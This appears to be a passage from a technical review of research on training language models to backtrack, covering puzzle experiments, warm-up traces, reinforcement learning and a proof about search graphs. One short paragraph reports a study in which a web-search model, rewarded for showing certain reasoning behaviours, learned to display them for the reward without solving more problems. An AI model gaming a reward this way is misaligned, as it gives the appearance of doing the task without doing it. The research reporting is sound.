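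*Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025), which shares two authors with the Countdown study, found the same pattern in a puzzle designed to bring it out. The model has to find a route through a graph with a chain of junctions. At each junction, a short path and a long path lead to the next one, and another path leads to a dead end. The researchers trained small models on depth-first traces, on routes without the dead ends, or on shortest routes, using the same number of training tokens for each. On graphs of depth 5, the model trained on traces found a valid route every time, compared with 11.16% of the time for the model trained on routes without dead ends and 0.0% for the one trained on shortest routes.

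The model trained on shortest routes could not tell which path was the short one, so it effectively guessed at each junction. The probability of guessing correctly at every junction is $1/(3 \times 4^{d-1})$ at depth $d$, or 1 in 768 at depth 5. Best-of-n sampling improved the scores about as much as independent guesses would, so the number of samples needed to match one long trace grew exponentially with depth. Mirtaheri and colleagues also prove an exponential gap for an idealised solver that can only look up the neighbours of points it has already reached. Applying this proof to real language models assumes that they face the same restriction, and the experiments are consistent with that assumption.

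### What reinforcement learning changed

After supervised training, Qin and colleagues trained both Countdown models further with GRPO on the same puzzles. The backtracking model improved at every budget and solved nearly 70% of the test puzzles at 4,096 tokens. The search program it had learned from solved only 57%, so the model was no longer just imitating it, and its overlap with the program also fell. Even so, the backtracking model only roughly matched what the direct model had achieved with repeated sampling before RL.

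GRPO made the direct model much better at answering in one attempt. The paper gives its score as 42.5% and also as 82 of 200 puzzles, which is 41%. Before GRPO, the model had already solved all 82 at least once in 64 samples, so RL made it reliable on puzzles that it could sometimes solve. But its samples also became more alike, and drawing more of them helped much less than before.

A larger budget means a longer trace for the backtracking model and more samples for the direct one, so the two curves don't show that backtracking protects a model from this loss of diversity. The backtracking model's traces may also have become more alike.

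Larger models lose diversity on Countdown too. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, examined an instruction-tuned Qwen model with 3 billion parameters at an early and a late point in GRPO training:

| Training step | pass@1 | pass@64 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 12.1% | 63.3% | 75.0% |
| 450 | 42.9% | 57.0% | 62.1% |

They traced most of the loss to the first operation. In a separate run with PPO on a pretrained Qwen model, they supplied the opening of a solution, meaning its first number and operator, and let the model continue. For openings that the trained model rarely chose, this raised the rate of valid solutions with that opening from 1.8% to 21.2%. The model could still complete many of these solutions, but it now rarely started them. A model that backtracks to the start gains little if it always considers the same few openings.

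RL can also move a model trained without search traces towards backtracking. Mirtaheri and colleagues trained a graph model only on routes without dead ends, but it sometimes took a wrong turn and recovered. They fine-tuned it repeatedly on its own successful answers, as in STaR. At depth 3, its success rate rose from 21.16% to 92.02% in four rounds, and its answers grew longer. Qin and colleagues' direct model probably had less opportunity to learn to backtrack this way, because a Countdown solution in its format always ended after three operations.

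The size of the gain from RL also varies between experiments. In *Learning Adaptive Parallel Reasoning with Language Models*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Countdown models of 228 million parameters. GRPO raised the accuracy of the one that wrote serial search traces by only 2.7 points, to 60.0%. They focused on a model that combines serial and parallel search. It can hand parts of the search tree to copies of itself, which work in parallel and report back only the solutions they find. With about 20,000 tokens per puzzle, it solved 80.1%, against 66.6% for repeated sampling from the serial model. GRPO raised the combined model's accuracy from 75.5% to 83.4%, almost entirely by making it use more copies. When Pan and colleagues forced it to use the maximum number of copies, its accuracy was 83.2% before RL and 83.3% after.

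### Repeated sampling without a perfect checker

The direct model's success on Countdown depends on a program that identifies correct solutions with negligible compute. The backtracking model does its own checking by comparing the result of every branch with the target. Qin and colleagues say their analysis applies to tasks where checking is easy. When they replaced the checker with a majority vote among the direct model's solutions, accuracy stayed close to that of a single attempt. Voting works poorly on Countdown because a puzzle can have several correct solutions, which split the vote. It works better in mathematics, where different derivations lead to the same final answer.

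Majority voting and trained reward models find only some of the correct answers that a perfect checker would. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Llama-3-8B-Instruct attempted problems from MATH, the dataset from which MATH-500 is drawn. The share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000, but the best result from majority voting or a trained reward model rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%. When a model's most common answer is wrong, drawing more samples makes majority voting more likely to select it.

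An imperfect checker has a similar ceiling. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability $p$, and the checker accepts correct answers with probability $\tau$ and wrong ones with probability $f$. If the system submits a random accepted answer, Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives its chance of success with $N$ samples as

$$S_N = \frac{\tau p}{s}\left(1-(1-s)^N\right), \qquad s = \tau p + f(1-p).$$

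Suppose a hard problem has $p = 0.02$ and the checker accepts every correct answer but also one wrong answer in ten. After 100 samples, there is an 87% chance that at least one is correct, but only a 17% chance that the system submits a correct answer. More samples don't help, because the number of accepted wrong answers grows in proportion to the number of correct ones.

Some tasks do have sound checkers. In *When More Sampling Hurts*, Bay and Yearick (2026) name proof assistants, which verify formal proofs by computer, and answer keys. Answer keys are available for training problems and benchmarks, but not for a user's new question. This gives backtracking an advantage that the Countdown comparison leaves out. RL can use a key during training to teach a model to check its own work, whereas best-of-n sampling needs one every time the model answers.

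Direct evidence from competition mathematics is mixed and mostly concerns prompting, not training. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (Gu, De and colleagues, 2026) tested reasoning models on the 30 problems of AIME 2025. A majority vote over independent answers was more accurate than repeatedly showing the model its previous answer and having it try again. Once the models had seen an earlier answer, they explored less and sometimes repeated it almost word for word. Long contexts were not the main problem, since adding 32,000 tokens of irrelevant text in a coding test left accuracy unchanged. However, the comparison matched the number of answers, not the computation, and the models wrote much less reasoning when they revised. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) fixed the budget at 16,000 tokens and found parallel reasoning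 about 22% more accurate than prompting a model to continue with "Wait".

Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *The Sequential Edge*, found the opposite. With equal token limits, sequential revision outperformed independent sampling in 43 of 45 comparisons on AIME and a set of graduate-level science questions. On AIME 2025, one large Qwen model scored 76.7% with six successive attempts and 30.0% with six independent ones. The limit of 4,096 tokens per attempt may account for much of this gap. When a model reaches the limit on a hard problem, a sequential attempt can continue the unfinished reasoning, while independent attempts each start again and may all run out at the same point.

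## Choosing the traces a model sees before reinforcement learning

RL affected Qin and colleagues' backtracking and direct models differently, so its effect seems to depend on what a model already does when RL begins. Two studies first posted in 2025 tested this by giving copies of the same model different warm-ups, then training them all with RL on the same kind of puzzle.

### Why Qwen improved and Llama did not

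In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) gave two pretrained models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, identical RL training on Countdown. Unlike the models in Stream of Search, which Kanishk Gandhi also led, these could already process language and do arithmetic. Half of the puzzles had three numbers and half had four. Training ran for 250 steps of PPO with four attempts per puzzle. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, and the right format earned a bonus of 0.1.

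Both models started with similarly low scores. Around step 30, Qwen's answers became much longer and more accurate. Qwen finished at about 60% and Llama at about 30%.

Gandhi and colleagues suspected that Qwen already behaved in ways that RL could build on. They looked for four behaviours, illustrated here with the puzzle of making 24 from 4, 6 and 8:

| Behaviour | What the model does | Example |
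|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checks a result against what the puzzle requires | "12 + 6 = 18, which is not 24" |
| Backtracking | Gives up an approach that is failing and revises it | "4 + 8 leads nowhere, so try 8 − 4" |
| Subgoal setting | Names an intermediate result to aim for | "First make a factor of 24" |
| Backward chaining | Reasons from the target back to the numbers | "24 is 6 × 4, so 4 and 8 must make 4" |

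The researchers counted each behaviour by showing every output to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, along with examples of the behaviour, and asking how many distinct times it occurred. This catches more than a search for "wait" would, but it counts only what a model puts into words. Late in training, Qwen stopped writing remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and simply tried combinations until one worked. A count of its written checks would have missed that it was still searching.

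Before RL, Qwen showed all four behaviours more often than either Llama-3.2-3B or Llama-3.1-70B, which is over twenty times larger than Qwen. The large Llama showed most of them more often than the small one, but it rarely backtracked. During RL, Qwen's verification and backtracking increased along with its accuracy, while the small Llama showed little of either throughout. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) starts from the now common finding that some base models backtrack before any RL.

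The proposed explanation is that RL can only amplify a behaviour that appears in successful attempts. Each training step here covered 256 puzzles and 1,024 attempts. If a model backtracks in one attempt in a thousand, a step contains about one such attempt, and RL reinforces it only if it ends in the right answer. If the model backtracks in one attempt in five, a step contains about 200, and some of them will probably succeed. This makes sense, but Qwen and Llama also differ in many other ways, including their pretraining data, so comparing them can't show that the behaviours caused the difference.

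### Giving Llama the behaviours

Gandhi and colleagues therefore changed how the models behaved before RL. They asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to solve Countdown games using only the behaviours they specified. One set of traces contained backtracking alone, three sets combined it with one other behaviour, and a fifth contained all four. Each warm-up fine-tuned a model on 1,000 traces from one set, going through them five times. They then ran the same RL as before.

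After these warm-ups, both models improved substantially during RL, and Llama now matched or exceeded Qwen. A thousand traces is far fewer than the 500,000 in Stream of Search, which also had to teach an untrained model arithmetic and notation.

During RL, the Llama model that had seen all four behaviours in the warm-up used backtracking and verification more often, and subgoal setting and backward chaining less often. But when a warm-up set paired either subgoal setting or backward chaining with only backtracking, that behaviour persisted through RL. A developer may therefore not need to get the mixture exactly right as long as it includes the useful behaviours, since RL can drop those that don't help.

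Two control sets tested whether the models had merely learned to write more. One had an empty chain of thought, and the other had one filled with placeholder tokens to match the length of the traces with all four behaviours. After a warm-up on either set followed by RL, Llama scored about 30% to 35%, roughly what it had reached without a warm-up, so extra length alone did not help it. The empty traces harmed Qwen, which stopped exploring the behaviours it had shown before.

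These controls contain no reasoning, and all five behaviour sets include backtracking. So although the experiment shows that written search helps Llama a great deal, we can't tell from it how much of the help comes from backtracking. A warm-up on direct solutions would have separated the benefit of backtracking from the benefit of seeing any worked Countdown solution.

In a further experiment, closer to that comparison, Gandhi and colleagues tested whether the behaviours could come from general mathematical text instead of Countdown traces. They had a larger model, Qwen-2.5-32B, look for the four behaviours in 200,000 documents from each of two mathematical web collections, OpenWebMath and FineMath. Backtracking and verification were infrequent in both. They then took two sets of documents from OpenWebMath, one with the behaviours and one with almost none, and had the same model rewrite each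 document as a question, a thought process and an answer. Each rewritten set had 8.3 million tokens.

Before RL on Countdown, Llama continued its pretraining on either the behaviour-rich set or the control set. It then performed about as well as Qwen if it had trained on the behaviour-rich set, but improved little if it had trained on the control. Both sets contain real mathematical reasoning in the same format, so neither format nor exposure to mathematics explains the gap. However, Qwen-2.5-32B was instructed to include the behaviours in the rewritten thoughts only for the behaviour-rich set, so some of the backtracking that Llama learned from may have come from the rewriting model and not the original documents. The result is still good evidence that the behaviours can carry over from mathematics to a puzzle, though it doesn't show whether they carry over from puzzles to mathematics.

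### Setting the number of backtracks

Cai and colleagues controlled the warm-up more tightly by setting how many times each trace backtracks. They used instruction-tuned models, mostly Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and puzzles from Reasoning Gym, a collection of tasks that programs can generate and check. The reward was 0.9 for a correct answer and 0.1 for the right format.

They first ran RL without a warm-up on eight tasks. On Countdown, which here used four to six numbers, the small Qwen model's accuracy rose from 0.4% to 47.9%. On Arc-1D, where the model has to infer from three examples how a row of coloured cells changes, accuracy rose from 1.8% to 23.4%. On Sudoku, accuracy stayed at 0.0% and the average reward stuck at 0.1. The model had learned to format its answers, but because every answer was wrong, it had nothing further to learn from.

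On most tasks, this training produced reasoning without backtracking. On Countdown the model did backtrack, but clumsily, by restarting the whole calculation. In one sample with a target of 194, it multiplies 2 by 14, adds 45, 17 and 8, and gets 98. Three attempts later, it writes "I need to find a different approach" but then repeats the same calculation with 2 and 14 swapped, and gets 98 again.

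Cai and colleagues next tried a warm-up on short traces from the models they had just trained. For each task, they collected the trained model's traces on new problems and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the correct ones before running RL on it. This worked better than RL alone on nearly all tasks. Both procedures used the same number of training steps, but the warm-up required more compute overall because its traces came from models that had already been through RL. The warm-up was impossible for Sudoku because there were no correct traces to collect.

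For three tasks, they then built traces with a chosen number of backtracks. On Countdown and Sudoku, a depth-first solver creates a tree in which each node is an intermediate step. The procedure starts at the node with the solution and follows the tree back to the root, which gives the direct solution. It then adds wrong branches from the tree as detours. Each detour ends with a return to the most recent valid decision point, and a trace with $k$ of these returns is a $k$-backtrack trace. In a simplified notation, traces for 4, 6 and 8 might read:

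```
No backtracks
8 - 4 = 4. 4 × 6 = 24. Solved

One backtrack
8 - 4 = 4. 4 + 6 = 10. Not 24. Go back to step 1.
4 × 6 = 24. Solved

Two backtracks
8 - 4 = 4. 4 + 6 = 10. Not 24. Go back to step 1.
6 - 4 = 2. Not 24. Go back to step 1.
4 × 6 = 24. Solved
```

These traces all end in success right after the last detour, unlike those in Stream of Search, because the procedure is given the answer and adds a fixed number of mistakes on the way to it.

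The detours are not always realistic either. One printed example computes 47 − 27 = 20 and 20 × 10 = 200, then tries 200 − 47 = 153. The reason given for rejecting this step is that 153 is not the target, but the step also breaks the rules by using 47 a second time.

Arc-1D has no such tree, so Cai and colleagues wrote a set of possible transformations by hand, such as removing isolated cells. A backtrack consists of trying a wrong transformation, finding that it doesn't reproduce the examples, and trying another.

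### What the number of backtracks changed

After a warm-up on one type of trace and then RL, the three models reached these accuracies, in percent:

| Task | Backtracks per trace | Qwen 3B | Qwen 7B | Llama 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arc-1D | 0 | 90.1 | 94.1 | 91.5 |
| | 1 | 86.9 | 92.1 | 85.3 |
| | 2 | 86.1 | 89.3 | 87.2 |
| | 3 | 84.8 | 91.4 | 82.6 |
| Countdown | 0 | 38.9 | 38.6 | 37.6 |
| | 1 | 69.7 | 59.4 | 63.0 |
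| | 2 | 60.8 | 57.7 | 48.2 |
| | 3 | 32.4 | 31.4 | 44.4 |
| Sudoku | 0 | 14.4 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| | 1 | 0.0 | 20.8 | 23.4 |
| | 5 | 28.9 | 32.1 | 25.2 |
| | 10 | 0.0 | 28.0 | 26.9 |

The clearest result is for Countdown, where traces with one backtrack beat direct solutions, which have none, by 21 to 31 points in all three models. Gandhi and colleagues did not make this comparison. Training on direct solutions before RL was also worse than no warm-up, since Qwen 3B reached 47.9% with RL alone and 38.9% after learning from them. The direct solutions probably taught the model to commit to a single line of reasoning, much as the empty traces had stopped the pretrained Qwen from exploring. With three backtracks per trace, however, both Qwen models did worse than with none.

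A trained model can backtrack more times than the traces in its warm-up did. On Countdown, the trained Qwen 3B's answers averaged 109 tokens when the warm-up traces had no backtracks and 796 tokens when they had one. A trace with one backtrack is only a few lines long, so the model probably learned to backtrack from the traces and then learned during RL to keep backtracking until it found a solution.

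This also means that the models being compared use different amounts of computation. The zero-backtrack model could write about seven answers in the time the one-backtrack model takes to write one. Cai and colleagues also typically allowed 4,000 to 8,000 tokens per attempt in RL after warm-ups on long traces, and 1,000 to 2,000 after warm-ups on short ones. The accuracies are for single attempts, so they don't contradict Qin and colleagues' result favouring repeated sampling.

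On Arc-1D, backtracking lowered accuracy by up to nine points. The average answer grew from 270 tokens with no backtracks to 474 with one, 665 with two and 889 with three. The models seem to have copied the number of backtracks they had seen, including the wrong guesses. Proposing a wrong transformation first doesn't help a model that could have named the right one straight away.

Cai and colleagues conclude that harder problems need more backtracks in the warm-up. They rank Arc-1D as the easiest task, mainly because the original model solved 1.8% of it, compared with 0.4% of Countdown and none of Sudoku. The scores on Arc-1D and Countdown are too close to zero to be strong evidence of which is easier, and other results in the same study suggest that Countdown is. RL without a warm-up reached 47.9% on Countdown and 23.4% on Arc-1D. QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model from the Qwen team that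 had no training on these puzzles, scored 51.5% on Countdown and 24.0% on Arc-1D.

A better explanation may be that the tasks need different amounts of search once the possible moves are clear. In Countdown, the moves are just the four arithmetic operations, and the difficulty is finding the right combination. In Arc-1D, the difficulty is working out which transformations are possible, and the traces show them. This would explain why direct solutions took Qwen 3B from 23.4% to 90.1% on Arc-1D but held it back on Countdown. Three tasks are too few to establish either explanation.

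The strangest results come from Qwen 3B, which scored 14.4% on Sudoku with no backtracks in its training traces, 0.0% with one, 28.9% with five and 0.0% with ten. Cai and colleagues attribute the zeros to too little or too much backtracking, but it is more likely that training collapsed in those two runs and that the number of backtracks was at most part of the reason. If one backtrack were simply too few, the model should have done even worse with none. The traces with one and ten backtracks also worked for the other two models, which scored between 20.8% and 28.0% with them.

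Long answers may have made the Sudoku runs fragile. After the warm-ups with backtracking, Qwen 3B's answers averaged 7,000 to 7,700 tokens, close to the RL limit of about 8,000. An attempt that reaches the limit before giving a final answer earns no reward. But the model whose warm-up used five backtracks did best even though it wrote the longest answers, averaging 7,691 tokens, so length can't be the whole explanation.

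The table reports one accuracy per combination, so it can't show how often repeat runs with the same traces would collapse or recover. Qwen 7B also scored below Qwen 3B in all four Countdown rows, once by ten points, which is another reason to distrust small differences. Llama scored only 1.7 points higher on Sudoku with ten backtracks than with five, though Cai and colleagues call ten markedly better. The results support using some backtracking on Sudoku, since every run that did not collapse beat the corresponding run without it, but they don't show whether five backtracks are better than ten.

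### Wrong answers and mismatched traces

Both groups also tested whether the traces have to be correct. Gandhi and colleagues made a version of their four-behaviour set in which every trace ended in a wrong answer. Llama fine-tuned on this version did as well after RL as Llama fine-tuned on the correct traces. Cai and colleagues ran a similar test with traces their own models had produced. Fine-tuning on incorrect traces before RL gave better results than RL alone on some of the eight tasks. In the first version of the study, incorrect traces led to slightly worse results overall than correct ones.

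A Countdown trace with a wrong final answer can still contain many correct steps. It may include a dozen correct calculations, with each result compared with the target and rejected for good reason, before ending in a mistake or without an answer. A model that imitates the trace learns to calculate, compare and go back, and RL then rewards the attempts that reach a correct answer. The experiments show that the final answer matters little in a warm-up. Researchers have separately tested whether wrong steps do as little harm, using corrupted traces in the distillation of mathematical reasoning.

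Jin, Paladugu and Xiong (2025), in *Beneficial Reasoning Behaviors in Agentic Search and Effective Post-training to Obtain Them*, found the same for models that answer questions by searching the web. Their four behaviours were checking information across sources, judging how authoritative a source is, adapting the search and recovering from errors. They selected traces from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash that showed all four, and used them to warm up Qwen3-1.7B. Its average scores on three benchmarks were:

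| Warm-up | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7% | 13.9% |
| Correct answers, whatever the behaviour | 12.6% | 20.0% |
| All four behaviours, correct answers only | 11.3% | 23.6% |
| All four behaviours, wrong answers only | 9.3% | 23.5% |

The warm-up that scored best after SFT was not the best after RL, so choosing by the SFT score would have been a mistake. However, the traces with all four behaviours were also longer. Those with correct answers averaged 5.9 steps, compared with 3.9 for the set chosen by answer alone, so some of the benefit may come from learning to keep searching.

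Jin and colleagues also tried to produce the behaviours without a warm-up, by adding 0.1 to the reward for each one that appeared in an attempt. The model learned to display the behaviours for the reward, mostly without solving more problems. Error recovery appeared in 86.5% of attempts, whereas ordinary RL had reduced it from 39.7% to 11.2%. But the model scored 7.8% on GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants, compared with 16.3% after ordinary RL, and it scored only half a point higher than ordinary RL on another benchmark.

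RL can also fail when the traces don't match their puzzles. Cai and colleagues took the best set of backtracking traces for each task and shuffled it, so that every puzzle was paired with another puzzle's trace. Each trace kept its structure and was still correct for its original puzzle. After a warm-up on these shuffled traces, followed by RL, the models scored 0.0% on all three tasks. On Countdown and Arc-1D, only models trained on fewer than about 5,000 shuffled examples earned any reward during RL, and they earned very little.

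A Countdown sample from one of these models looks like backtracking. The model subtracts 48 from 951 and gets 885 instead of 903. It writes "Wait", goes back to step 2, and reaches 933, which it calls the solution. Its final answer is then a different calculation that uses 36 twice and doesn't equal 933. Shuffling had trained the model to write text unrelated to the puzzle's numbers, so all its attempts fail and RL has no success to reinforce.

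A trace's final answer can be wrong, but its steps have to address the problem. On Arc-1D, the content of the steps mattered far more than backtracking did, so it is too simple to conclude that behaviour matters more than correct content.

### Choosing an amount without a solver

A solver can identify which branches fail and where the last good decision was, so researchers can set the number of backtracks in a trace. But in a competition problem, one person may abandon an approach that another could make work, and the error that caused an attempt to fail may go unnoticed for several steps. Two readers could therefore count different numbers of backtracks in the same text.

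A puzzle generator also produces problems of similar difficulty, so one setting can suit them all, but a collection such as MATH mixes easy and hard problems. The Arc-1D results suggest that traces with unnecessary detours would make a model worse on the easy ones. Finding the best setting by trial also takes a lot of compute. The table of accuracies above required 36 warm-ups, each with its own RL run, on models of at most seven billion parameters.

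*SkillFactory* (Sprague, Lu and colleagues, 2025) needs no solver because it builds traces from a model's own attempts. The model tries each problem 64 times and writes four assessments of each attempt. A program checks these assessments against the known answer and keeps the accurate ones. It then strings together several attempts with their assessments, joined by phrases such as "Let me reconsider", and puts a correct attempt last. The traces therefore contain mistakes that the model really makes, which is an advantage over a solver's dead ends.

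They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on such traces for Countdown with three numbers, ran GRPO on three-number puzzles as well, and tested the model on games with four to six numbers. They compared this with several alternatives, including STaR and distillation from DeepSeek-R1:

| Warm-up | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9% | 15.8% |
| STaR | 2.6% | 9.7% |
| Traces from DeepSeek-R1 | 11.7% | 21.2% |
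| SkillFactory traces | 2.8% | 25.1% |

As with the web-search models, the score before RL was a poor predictor of the score after it. The SkillFactory warm-up barely improved the model's accuracy, but it prepared the model better for RL than traces from a much stronger model did. STaR, which trains only on correct attempts, made the model perform worse after RL than it did with no warm-up, as direct solutions did in the study by Cai and colleagues.

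The model's assessments of its own answers were less reliable outside the puzzle it had trained on. Sprague and colleagues scored them with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and missed cases. For recognising correct answers, the score was 0.96 on three-number Countdown, 0.65 with four numbers and 0.35 on three-digit multiplication. For recognising wrong answers, it stayed above 0.8, but a high score is easier to get when most answers are wrong.

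For mathematics, SkillFactory built traces from problems in OpenThoughts, a public collection of reasoning data, and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them. After RL, the model first trained on 1,000 SkillFactory traces scored 64.6% on MATH-500, compared with 59.1% for RL alone and 58.6% for the model first trained on 10,000 traces from QwQ. On the 2025 AIME, the model trained on QwQ traces scored highest at 15.3%, compared with 9.7% for SkillFactory and 5.4% for RL alone. Increasing the number of SkillFactory traces from 1,000 to 10,000 lowered the average score over four benchmarks from 42.1% to 40.6%.

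Each attempt in these traces is a complete solution, so the model learns to assess a finished answer and start again. Unlike the solver's traces, they contain no examples of going back to an intermediate step and keeping the good work before it. The number of attempts in a trace is random, up to a fixed maximum, and does not depend on how hard the problem is.

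## A proof about when training teaches a model to leave dead ends

In the Countdown experiments by Cai and colleagues, a model warmed up on direct solutions did worse after RL than one with no warm-up. In their ICML paper *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models*, Wei and Kim (2026) prove a related result for a much simpler model. (RLVR, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is another name for RL on outcome rewards.) They treat reasoning as searching for a path through a graph. SFT on shortest paths doesn't teach their model to get out of dead ends, but RL does. SFT also works if the examples include backtracking.

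### A graph with dead ends

The search starts at a fork with $W$ branches. Each branch is a chain of $K$ links ending in a leaf, and one of the $W$ leaves is the target. A link is two points joined by $L$ parallel edges. Single edges connect the fork to the first link, each link to the next, and the last link to the leaf, so a leaf is $2K+1$ steps from the fork. Choosing a branch is like choosing an approach to a problem, and a wrong leaf is where that approach fails.

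The model sees only the edge it has just crossed and the direction in which it crossed it. For each such state $s$ and each possible next move $a$ it has one adjustable number $\Theta_{s,a}$, and a softmax turns these numbers into probabilities:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\Theta_{s,a}}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\Theta_{s,a'}}}.$$

Pretraining teaches the model which moves are legal and makes them all equally likely, including a step straight back over the same edge. Suppose the model is returning to the fork and has just crossed a link. One edge leads towards the fork and $L$ edges lead back into the branch, so the model continues its retreat with probability $1/(L+1)$. At the next link, $L$ of the $L+1$ edges lead towards the fork, so it continues with probability $L/(L+1)$.

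With five parallel edges per link, the model continues in the same direction with these probabilities:

| Direction | Next step | After pretraining | After SFT on shortest paths | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the leaf | Cross a link | 5/6 | 1 | 1 |
| Towards the leaf | Take a single edge | 1/6 | 1 | 1 |
| Towards the fork | Cross a link | 5/6 | 5/6 | 1 |
| Towards the fork | Take a single edge | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 |

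The values of 1 are limits, which training approaches as closely as one likes in finite time.

### Why shortest paths don't teach a retreat

For SFT, Wei and Kim use shortest paths from the start to the leaves, which correspond to direct solutions. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{SFT}}}{\partial \Theta_{s,a}} = d(s)\,\big(\pi(a \mid s) - p(a \mid s)\big),$$

where $d(s)$ is the share of training steps that start in state $s$, and $p(a \mid s)$ is how often the examples then make move $a$. In every state that faces a leaf, the examples always continue forwards, so training pushes the probability of continuing towards 1.

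A shortest path never includes the fork, so $d(s)$ is 0 for all backward states. The gradient is therefore also 0, and the probabilities stay at their pretrained values of $L/(L+1)$ and $1/(L+1)$ however long the model trains on these paths.

### How reinforcement learning trains the retreat

In RL, the model starts at the fork and moves until it reaches the target $x$. The reward for an attempt $y$ with $|y|$ steps is

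$$r(x,y) = \mathbf{1}\{y \text{ reaches } x\} - \beta\,|y|,$$

and the proof sets $\beta = 1$. Since the model will usually enter some wrong branches first, its attempts include backward states, and these now receive a gradient. Take a state $s$ with two kinds of move, continuing ($a_1$) and turning round ($a_0$). Write $h_x(a)$ for the expected number of steps still needed after move $a$, and $d_x(s)$ for the expected number of visits to $s$. RL makes continuing more likely when

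$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[\,d_x(s)\,\big(h_x(a_0) - h_x(a_1)\big)\,\big] > 0,$$

that is, when continuing saves steps on average over all possible targets.

In the proof, the learning signal comes entirely from the length penalty, although Wei and Kim describe this as learning from outcome reward alone. Every attempt continues until it succeeds, so every attempt earns the same reward of 1, which drops out of the gradient. In the usual RL set-up, by contrast, an attempt can fail and earn nothing. Wei and Kim expect a limit on the number of steps to have the same effect as the penalty. In a simulation with PPO, they cut attempts off at twice the current average search time and reduced the penalty to 0.0003 per step, and the model still learned to retreat.

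The proof has two phases because a backward state is ambiguous early in training. A model that is partway along a branch and facing the fork may be returning from a wrong leaf, or it may have turned around by chance on its way to the right one. If the branches are long and few, the second possibility can outweigh the first, and RL then at first makes the model less likely to go back to the fork.

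In the first phase, the model learns to continue forwards at every depth. As chance turns become rarer, facing the fork becomes a better sign that the branch has failed. Wei and Kim track this at each depth with the ratio of the steps that a continued retreat saves on wrong branches to the steps it adds on the right one, both weighted by the number of visits. The ratio grows at least as fast as $e^{2t}$ in training time $t$ until it passes 1, and it never falls back after that. They work this out in full for $L = 1$ and extend it to larger $L$ by treating each link as two steps.

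The second phase begins when the ratio exceeds 1 everywhere. All the preferences for continuing then grow at a constant rate, and the probabilities of continuing approach 1. The trained model walks to the end of a branch, walks all the way back if the leaf is wrong, and chooses a branch again.

### The search times for one graph

Wei and Kim prove that the expected search time is $\Theta(WK)$ steps for the RL model and $\Theta(WL^K)$ for the SFT model, where $\Theta$ means that the time grows in proportion to the expression. When they ran RL on a graph with $W = 15$, $K = 15$ and $L = 5$, the search time converged to $4WK = 900$ steps. A direct count gives 899, because the model enters 14 wrong branches on average, takes 31 steps into each and 31 steps back out, and then takes 31 steps to the target.

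For the SFT model, $WL^K$ is $15 \times 5^{15}$, or about $4.6 \times 10^{11}$. This is an order of growth and not a count of steps, and the actual number is larger. To leave a wrong branch, the model has to make the right choice twice per link, with probabilities 5/6 and 1/6. If it fails once, it goes straight back to the leaf, because SFT has made forward moves certain. The chance of getting through all 15 links in one go is

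$$\left(\frac{5}{6} \times \frac{1}{6}\right)^{15} \approx \frac{1}{7.2 \times 10^{12}}.$$

Wei and Kim's appendix gives a recurrence for the time needed to leave one branch. For this graph, the solution is about $3 \times 10^{13}$ steps, or $4 \times 10^{14}$ for 14 wrong branches. The time grows as $((L+1)^2/L)^K$ rather than $L^K$, and $(L+1)^2/L$ is 7.2 here. The appendix proves only that the SFT model needs at least on the order of $WL^K$ steps, so the theorem understates the gap for a graph like this one, though the gap is still exponential.

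SFT also makes the search much slower than it was before. By Wei and Kim's formula, the pretrained model needs

$$(2W-1)\left(1+K+\frac{K}{L}\right)\big(1+K(L+1)\big) = 29 \times 19 \times 91 \approx 50{,}000$$

steps. It wanders, but a wrong turn during a retreat costs it little, because it may soon turn round again. After SFT on shortest paths, each wrong turn costs a trip to the leaf. The damage comes from learning to go forwards reliably without learning to go back, which may be part of the reason why direct solutions made a poor warm-up on Countdown.

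### Supervised fine-tuning on texts with retreats

A further theorem covers SFT on attempts generated by the converged RL model. These attempts include wrong branches and the way back from them, so $d(s)$ is also above 0 for the backward states, where the examples always continue towards the fork. The same gradient formula then pushes all four probabilities towards 1, and the search time is again $\Theta(WK)$. The exponential gap therefore depends on whether the training data contain retreats, not on SFT itself.

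The proof of this theorem requires only examples that visit every backward state and continue towards the fork from there, whether or not RL produced them. A short program could write such examples by walking to a leaf, back to the fork and into another branch. Well-made synthetic traces should therefore teach this model just as well as traces from RL. Wei and Kim don't draw this inference, but they ran a closely related simulation. On graphs with six branches of six links, they assumed that SFT had taught the model to continue from a random share of the backward states, and the search time fell as the share grew.

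The result depends on the examples being well-made. Each state has its own parameters, so the model doesn't learn to backtrack from a state if the examples never show it. If some examples abandoned a sound branch halfway, the model would learn to abandon it as often as they do.

*Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists Wei and Kim's result with studies suggesting that SFT mainly reshapes a model's behaviour. The survey correctly describes the result as one about shortest paths, but the theorem on traces with retreats is evidence against this view of SFT.

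Experiments with language models lend the inference some support. Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues (2026), in *Search, Fail, Recover*, used a hidden graph in which the model sees only the moves available from its current point, and a legal move can lead to a dead end several steps later. They fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a small model that already has a reasoning mode, on 300 training problems. After SFT on correct paths alone, it solved 3.8% of the test problems. In the other condition, the model also explored the graphs, a program marked the branches that failed, and further SFT taught the model to name the point to return to. This version solved 76.5%, averaging 11 steps instead of 24. Some of the gain may come from the extra rounds of training.

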